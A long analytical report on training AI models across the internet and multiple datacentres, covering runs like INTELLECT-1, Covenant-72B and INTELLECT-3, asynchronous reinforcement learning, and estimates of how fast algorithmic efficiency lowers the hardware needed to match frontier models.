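Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic, so chips training larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting. SWARM, a 2023 method, uses this effect and sends work around computers that are slow or have dropped out. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) describes a test in which SWARM trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed. Long argues that compression and spare copies of the layers make the slowdown negligible, but he wrote the article for Pluralis, a company that builds this kind of system and so has a stake in the answer.

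Pluralis' own method, Protocol Models, restricts the numbers passed between layers to a small set of patterns, which reduces the amount of data sent by up to 100 times. A 100-fold reduction would cut the 150 years to a year and a half. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and that it also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers. Splitting a model by layer doesn't change the calculation, so any loss in quality comes from the compression. Epoch AI gives no figure for that loss.

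A more radical idea is to train each block of a model separately, with its own goal, so that the blocks don't need to exchange gradients. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) came within about 3% of the loss of ordinary training. But it used a tiny model that predicts text one byte at a time, and trained most versions on one machine.

### What groups have trained so far

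| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | internet, up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | internet, up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
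| K2 (LLM360) | one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta, 2023) | one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

The scores come from tests that Lidin and colleagues ran on all five models. MMLU is an exam with four possible answers per question, so guessing gives 25%. Consilience scored no better than that at the stage they tested.

INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo, with 100 inner steps between exchanges and 8-bit updates. Its groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging data. Epoch AI rates its general ability as about equal to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. By that comparison, training over the internet reduced the model's quality only slightly.

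Covenant-72B performed about as well as K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, which were trained on ordinary clusters, and used less compute than either. Lidin and colleagues did not control for differences in data or methods, so much of this may be due to better training text. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B scored higher on several other tests, and neither was close to the frontier by 2026.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, and at least 70 participants did over its course. An average of 17 groups contributed to each round, in return for rewards on the Bittensor blockchain. To catch faulty or dishonest work, a checking program tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model's predictions. It also compared a group's progress on its assigned text with that on other text, which helps expose participants who copy someone else's update.

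Contributors still had to own or rent a server with eight B200s, and only the traffic between servers went over the internet. At the paper's settings, the run would take about 80 days, and renting the contributing GPUs at the posted prices quoted earlier would cost about $2 million. Training over the internet let people pool their servers, but it did not make the hardware cheaper.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training per round and only 70 seconds of communication, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. The communication time is hard to reconcile with that limit, because each group downloads the updates of all the others, and a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. With 20 groups, the downloads should take about ten minutes. The reported time would fit a connection eight times faster, so the limit may have been 500 megabytes per second,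 or may have applied to each GPU separately. Each group's downloads also grow with the number of groups, so a network of thousands would need a different way to combine updates.

### Could internet training catch up with the frontier?

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be what stops it. By its estimate, 4-bit numbers and sparser updates would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger, with 64 times the compute. Streaming would allow another doubling in size, or four times the compute. Together that would give

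6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

a little less than GPT-4's training compute. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the simulations of older chips, was more pessimistic. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he calls frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. The runs since then have mostly used servers, so they don't contradict him about ordinary computers.

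Finding enough chips is a bigger problem. Covenant-72B's batch size and round length imply that its network averaged about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, over 4,000 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater site. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than Fairwater. That seems too high, since the 160 B200s described in the paper have a combined rated speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

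Finishing a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days would take about 14,000 groups working at the speed the Covenant-72B groups achieved, with 115,000 B200s between them. If the sixfold penalty for 10,000 groups is right, they would also need several times more compute to reach the same quality.

Internet training has grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grew 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But compute grew only eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, a rate that would not close the gap. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend.

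Epoch AI looks at two existing networks to gauge how far the growth could go. The first is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is about the compute used to train GPT-4 and a twenty-fifth of that used to train Grok 4.

Even this estimate is generous. Long gives a peak half as high and notes that it was temporary. The calculation also assumes that every operation counts towards training; at 30% utilisation, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. However, gaming cards have become much faster since the network's peak in 2020, especially at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training.

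The second network is Bitcoin, whose operators have invested about $30 billion in equipment. That would buy roughly one of the gigawatt-scale sites described earlier, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines cannot train language models, so the comparison only shows how much people will invest when a network pays them. Investment is a better guide than electricity use to how large a training network could grow, because AI hardware costs far more per watt than Bitcoin's machines. Long instead uses Bitcoin's electricity consumption, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022 and suggests a much larger network.

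From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, internet runs would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. They would take about three to six years if they grew fourfold a year, which is the rate at which they are closing the gap with frontier runs. Even on the Bitcoin comparison, internet runs would reach their limit of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2028, when frontier runs would be at about 10²⁹ if they kept growing fivefold a year. This strengthens Epoch AI's overall view that internet training won't catch up this decade.

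Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using more than 800 such machines.

### Linking several giant datacentres

A company that owns several large datacentres can connect them with its own fibre and train one model across all of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites in a ring. They would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4's training compute.

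The example uses ordinary data parallelism, so there is no loss in quality. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. At 16 bits per gradient and 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second, one exchange takes

72 × 10¹² × 16 / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds.

Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fibre. Even if the chips were idle during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of building the datacentres and about 0.3% of the $150 billion for the servers. Each link would be a hundred million times faster than a 60-megabit home connection and 30 times faster than a major transatlantic cable.

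Low-communication training can remove the need for most of that bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same distances. In a simulation with eight datacentres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. In real training runs, its average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

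The groups in Google's system don't wait for each other. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and a group that breaks down can rejoin later. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, and found that dividing them into eight groups kept 88% of the cluster's capacity doing useful work. With a single group, the figure was 58%, even when the group could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing a large cluster of old chips in this way could greatly reduce the losses from breakdowns.

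The method also works with a mixture of chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of TPU, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest. The model did about as well as one trained with all the groups waiting for each other, and training avoided that idle time. A company could therefore add older chips to a run on newer ones. But this model trained on only 26 billion tokens, and Google's experiments used thousands of real chips, not millions.

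Despite these results, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can get enough power there. Long links add points of failure, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. In the 10-gigawatt example, even the smallest site would use about as much power as Colossus and hold more than 100,000 of Nvidia's latest GPUs. Few organisations could build such a network. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own datacentres with enough compute for frontier training, even across several locations.

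## Has reinforcement learning made giant clusters unnecessary?

Reinforcement learning has made a single giant cluster less important, but one is still useful. Most of the chip time in this kind of training goes into generating attempts, which slower or scattered chips can do. Updating the model still takes a group of tightly linked chips, and the model needs pretraining first. A large cluster also produces results sooner.

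### Lockwood's argument

Glenn Lockwood helped support the training of a very large model at Microsoft, then moved to VAST, a storage company. In May 2026, he published *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), a short conference talk that he calls part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. His new job probably doesn't explain his view, since he also expects less demand for extremely fast data access, which would hardly help a storage company.

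Lockwood starts with events that OpenAI and Microsoft announced publicly. In May 2024, Microsoft said it had built a giant supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor. In February 2025, OpenAI released a very large model at 15 times the price per token of its mainstream model, GPT-4o. It announced in April that it would withdraw the large model, and shut it down in July. Lockwood doesn't name the model, but the dates fit GPT-4.5.

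Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, evidently o1, on a smaller and older machine. He argues that the two models came out too close together to have shared a cluster, that Microsoft never mentioned a second giant machine, and that OpenAI never released a video about how hard the reasoning model was to train. The last two points are weak evidence because companies say so little about their clusters. Even if he is right, a reasoning model starts from a pretrained one, and Lockwood doesn't discuss where OpenAI did that pretraining.

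Lockwood also concludes that the giant sites still being built were meant for a problem that no longer exists, and that companies are finishing them mostly because of sunk costs. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, just after GPT-4 came out, and the site is due for completion in 2026. These dates show that Microsoft planned Fairwater before reasoning models appeared, but not that it would plan anything different today.

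### Why slower chips can generate the attempts

As in inference, memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate attempts. A chip working on many attempts at once can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. But it must read each attempt's stored context separately, and that context grows with every token. During the update, the chip already has the whole text of each attempt and can process all its tokens together, so arithmetic speed matters more.

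Cheaper chips tend to be closer to expensive ones in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that uses three types of chip. The last two columns below show each chip's speeds divided by its hourly cost.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Cost per hour | TFLOP/s per hourly dollar | GB/s per hourly dollar |
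|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 800 | $0.22 | 436 | 3,636 |
| A910X (apparently a Huawei Ascend) | 313 | 1,935 | $0.67 | 467 | 2,888 |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | $2.00 | 495 | 1,675 |

For the same money, the H800 provides slightly more arithmetic than the other two chips, but less than half the memory bandwidth of the BI-V150. Li and colleagues therefore ran the updates on H800s and used all three types to generate attempts. They got the most tokens per dollar when they generated attempts on only the two cheaper types. Adding H800s made generation faster but yielded fewer tokens per dollar.

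The cheaper BI-V150 slowed down as the text grew, so the scheduling software moved the longest attempts to H800s when it could. The mixed-chip tests used a model of only 8 billion parameters. A frontier model has to be split over many more of the cheaper chips, so their slower links would matter more.

### Training without waiting

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the model. Li and colleagues found that attempts at the same problem can differ tenfold in length. Because a batch is complete only when its slowest attempt ends, most of the chips sit idle while the last few attempts finish.

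Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by using separate groups of chips. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one group generating attempts continuously while the other trains on whichever have finished. The groups can also split the model across their chips in different ways, which *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes is hard when generation and training share the same chips.

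The drawback is that the attempts come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. The update can correct for this by comparing how likely each version is to write a given token, but the correction becomes unreliable if the versions differ too much. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested delays of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned as well as it did with no delay. A new version can therefore take several minutes to reach a distant site while the chips there continue with the old one.

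### INTELLECT-2

In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used this tolerance for delay to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' computers around the world generated attempts at maths and coding problems, and the company updated the model on a central cluster that it trusted.

Sending each new version to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average:

62 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits / 840 seconds ≈ 590 megabits per second.

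The central cluster needed about 22 minutes for each round of training, so it seldom had to wait. A volunteer with a 60-megabit home connection would take 2.3 hours to download the model and would fall six rounds behind. Memory is less of an obstacle, because generating with a model of this size takes about 64 gigabytes for the parameters, which a few gaming cards can hold, while training it takes about 512 gigabytes.

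Because anyone could join, Prime Intellect also had to check that volunteers ran the right model. Its software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens. A trusted machine recalculated a sample of these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the volunteer generated the text, because it could process all the tokens at once. If the results didn't match, the company rejected the work and removed the volunteer.

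Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as much compute as training. This is surprisingly high. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the team would have had to generate 13 or 14 tokens for every one used in training. They discarded groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since these teach the model nothing, but this would explain the ratio only if they discarded more than nine tenths of the text. They may have counted the GPUs' capacity rather than the arithmetic the GPUs performed.

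The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the reasoning model it started from. It scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with QwQ-32B's 76.6%, and was slightly worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that scattered computers can do most of the computation in reinforcement learning, but little evidence of how strong a model they could produce.

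### Sending only what changed

Researchers have since found that they can send much less data to the chips that generate attempts by sending only the numbers that have changed. Each reinforcement learning update changes the parameters very slightly, with a step size about a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. The central cluster keeps 32-bit parameters but rounds them to 16 bits before sending them, and most of the changes are too small to affect the rounded numbers. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that only 1–3% of the 16-bit numbers change per step in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

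Sending only those numbers gives every site an exact copy of the new version. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the data 79-fold. The same reduction would cut INTELLECT-2's download to about 0.8 gigabytes, which would take under two minutes on a home connection. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about 100-fold, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that works over the public internet. Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions and came within 9% of the speed of a single datacentre with fast links.

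Companies also use this method commercially. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its Composer 2 model with generation clusters in the United States and Europe. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the training cluster uploaded the model's changes to ordinary cloud storage after every step and each generation cluster downloaded them, with no direct link between the two. Ruan and colleagues report that the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, so the method can work for large models too.

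A company with many users could also generate attempts on the GPUs that serve them when demand is low. A frontier company could therefore do much of its reinforcement learning on chips it already has for inference. *ROSE* (2026) describes such a system and reports that sending a full set of parameters between datacentres can take up to 145 seconds even over very fast links, and that the time grows quickly with the size of the model.

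### INTELLECT-3 and what it started from

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place, on 512 Nvidia H200s with fast links. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's reinforcement learning used 16 servers for training and 44 for generation. The generation servers worked independently, and their total speed grew in proportion to their number. An earlier setup that joined them into one system had soon stopped getting faster as servers were added.

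To avoid waiting for long attempts, the servers switched to each new version of the model mid-attempt. The team discarded any attempt that had passed through more than eight versions. Each training step took about 25 minutes, and more than twice as long without these switches.

INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai made from the same pretrained model, scored 82.0% and 61.5%. Prime Intellect measured these scores itself, but it published the tests so that others can repeat them. Its work on INTELLECT-3 took two months, including experiments. At 30% utilisation, the whole cluster could have done about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, about 1/600 of the estimate for Grok 4.

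That figure leaves out the work of other companies. Z.ai had already pretrained the model, and before reinforcement learning began, Prime Intellect trained it on more than 200 billion tokens of examples, many of them reasoning texts generated by DeepSeek-R1. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the published parameters of Kimi 2.5. The Shenzhen team that trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Ascend chips also started from a finished model. A developer can avoid pretraining if somebody else has published a strong enough model, but a company trying to build the best model in the world has to do it itself.

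The cluster that updates the model may also have to be large. If a frontier developer used 100,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning and divided them as Prime Intellect did, nearly 27,000 would be in the tightly linked training group. That is slightly more than the number of A100s usually said to have trained GPT-4. Low-communication training could perhaps split this group as well, but with some loss of quality.

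### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The main reply to Lockwood is that the saving was temporary. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) agrees that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, and that reasoning methods made this possible. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on everything after it. Reasoning methods made extra compute in the later stages much more useful, so a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

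In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on later training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more training problems and more time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model. It also points out that a large model can write training text for a smaller one, so GPT-4.5 may have been useful inside OpenAI even if it was too expensive to offer to customers.

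Reinforcement learning was cheap in 2024 mainly because developers had only just begun to scale it up. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the compute used for it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate and at constant prices, the $2 million in the example would become $200 million after eight months, and the whole run would cost more than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI expected such fast growth to last little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. A shortage of good training problems could slow the growth in reinforcement learning.

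This argument strongly supports continued growth in training compute, but it supports the need for giant clusters less strongly, because developers can spread much of the added compute over other sites if most of it goes into generating attempts.

Experiments, the smaller runs that test new methods, can also run on separate clusters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In Epoch's example, the final run cost only about $200 million, and most of the rest presumably paid for experiments.

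### What developers built in 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not published the model's training compute, so outsiders cannot check Epoch AI's forecast directly. Developers' purchases are easier to follow, and they fit poorly with Lockwood's idea of sunk costs. In July 2026, nearly two years after the first reasoning model came out, Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity. It could have ordered less if it thought large amounts of compute were no longer worth the money.

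Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, but Downing estimates that most of its compute spending goes to research and development. Anthropic hasn't said how it divides that spending among pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, or how many chips it uses for a single training run.

Large pretraining runs have continued too. Meituan used more than 50,000 chips to pretrain LongCat-2.0, though it needed that many partly because each chip was slow. The best example on Lockwood's side is Composer 2, which Cursor trained across several regions. Ruan and colleagues say Cursor did so because no single region had room for the trainer, the generation chips and the hundreds of thousands of simulated work environments. Splitting the training for lack of space doesn't show that Cursor had no use for a larger site.

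### What a large cluster buys

Lockwood himself gives good reasons to want a large cluster. In his example, a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000. Both runs use the same number of GPU-hours, but on the larger cluster engineers watch over the run for days instead of weeks, and a run that goes wrong wastes less time. He says that in data from a couple of dozen commercial training runs, developers chose shorter runs on medium-sized models, but he doesn't give the sizes of the clusters.

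His example assumes that training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. Once the batch exceeds its critical size, the speedup is smaller than that, so the run on 100,000 GPUs would probably take longer than three days and cost more in total.

The shorter runs help most when each experiment depends on the last. Ten clusters of 10,000 GPUs can finish ten such runs in a month, and one cluster of 100,000 can do the same if scaling is perfect. But the small clusters deliver all their results at the end of the month, while the large one delivers a result every three days, which researchers can use to plan the next run. For a company in a close race, this may be worth the extra cost and trouble of building one large site.

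Reinforcement learning benefits less from a larger cluster, because the model has to write each attempt one token at a time. INTELLECT-3's attempts can be up to 65,536 tokens long, and at 50 tokens per second, an attempt of that length takes about 22 minutes no matter how many other chips are available. More chips allow more attempts at once, but finishing the longest ones sooner requires faster memory or a smaller model.

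## How fast do better methods lower the hardware needed?

Better methods probably reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance several-fold each year. If this continues, a training run with as much compute as GPT-4's could match Grok 4 about three years after Grok 4's release. But the companies with the most chips use better methods too, so a small cluster can reproduce old capabilities with less and less compute without catching up with the newest ones.

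### From operations to chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed falls r-fold each year, then after t years it is

original compute / r^t.

Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a threefold reduction each year, matching it after three years would take

5 × 10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. With a sixfold reduction, it would take 5 × 10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. The table adds two faster rates that one researcher has proposed, and converts the compute into A100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

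| Reduction per year | Time to halve | FLOP needed after three years | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,100 |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 1.2 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 2 |

The last row is hard to believe. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 4 billion parameters, and there is no good evidence that such a small model could match Grok 4. Even if the compute needed falls 60-fold in some years, it is unlikely to do so three years in a row.

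### How researchers estimate the rate

The estimate of roughly threefold comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. A model's loss, or prediction error, falls as it gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). They fitted the formula

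loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β,

in which each parameter and each token counts for more as the years t go by. Compute is proportional to N × D, so after t years the same loss takes e^((a+b)t) times less compute. In the best fit, the compute needed halved about every 8 months, which is a little under threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from about fivefold a year down to 1.8-fold.

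The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly wrong. Ho returns to this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, citing the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho accepts that this objection may be devastating. The effect of better methods is also hard to separate from that of more compute, because developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time.

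Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. Their team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models. They then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Among frontier models, better methods added 0.297 a year on top of what more compute would explain. The yearly reduction in compute is therefore

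e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This figure depends heavily on which Llama generation they use. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold reduction and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and they could not explain the difference. Their full range is from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. Capability is measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve levels on the index, the researcher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median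 reduction in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

The results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the average is not very reliable. In the comments on the full post, a critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had inflated the result because their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the researcher repeated the analysis without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that objection.

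Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. The data leave out many closed models, such as OpenAI's o1, because outsiders lack good estimates of their compute. If o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, the compute needed to reach that level later fell less steeply than it appears. Overall, the researcher expects a 20-fold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Even the critic thought threefold a year was too low an estimate for catching up with existing models.

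OpenAI used 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. By one rough estimate, OpenAI could have matched it in 2024 with about 1/170 of the operations, a reduction of about 3.6-fold a year. The estimate is the product of guesses about several separate improvements, including one for methods that OpenAI has never published. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam. From this, Epoch AI calculates a similar reduction of two- to fivefold a year.

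Ho reviewed estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold and settled on a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most of the estimates, this guess includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "severalfold a year".

### How much of the gain comes from better data

These estimates count any change that saves compute, including better training text. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the gain. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily and add text generated for training by other models.

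*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with 2019, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so at least some of the benefits overlap. Estimates that multiply many separate improvements, like the one for GPT-3, may be too high for the same reason.

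Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from poor text as well as good. If so, better public data especially helps people with little hardware. But their runs used about two million times less compute than GPT-4's, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions. They also left out text written by other models and the private data that frontier companies spend billions of dollars on.

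They also point out that much research on model design has aimed to make larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. This work may save no operations in a small run.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

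They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change in method | Estimated reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,400-fold |

The second row is the switch to the Chinchilla scaling law. Before 2022, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of text they used, and the waste grew with the size of the run. The first two rows make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from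 new methods than small developers have.

The figures for large runs are uncertain. The biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the trend leads to a large error in the estimate at 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the paper for extending its results across five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent far less time on scaling them up.

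The estimated rate of improvement also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a transformer without experts. Anyone planning a run on old chips today already has the transformer, so past rates that include the switch from LSTMs may overstate how much hardware new methods will save from now on.

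The compute needed to catch up still fell quickly in MIRI's data, which begin in 2023, years after developers had moved to transformers. Better data, reinforcement learning and learning from stronger models are more likely explanations for that fall than the change in architecture.

Access to hardware also affects who discovers new methods. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the most important ones had required large amounts of compute to develop and test. A method that helps only in large runs can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a group with little hardware may overlook it.

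### Why the frontier stays out of reach

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget produces a better model each year. This also helps large developers, who can stay ahead while others reach their earlier capabilities.

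On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a developer who uses the same amount of compute every year gains about 0.3 points a year from better methods. The frontier gains about 0.55 points a year because the leaders also increase their compute. The developer with constant compute therefore falls behind by about another 0.25 points each year, roughly a quarter of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

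A developer whose compute grows as fast as the leaders' stays a constant distance behind. If both use equally good methods, the delay in years is

ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain from methods).

With 50 times less compute than the leader, fivefold growth and a threefold gain from methods, this is

ln 50 / ln 15 ≈ 1.4 years,

or about 17 months. With a sixfold gain it is about 14 months. Faster progress in methods shortens the delay, but the follower's model is still just as far behind the leader's newest one.

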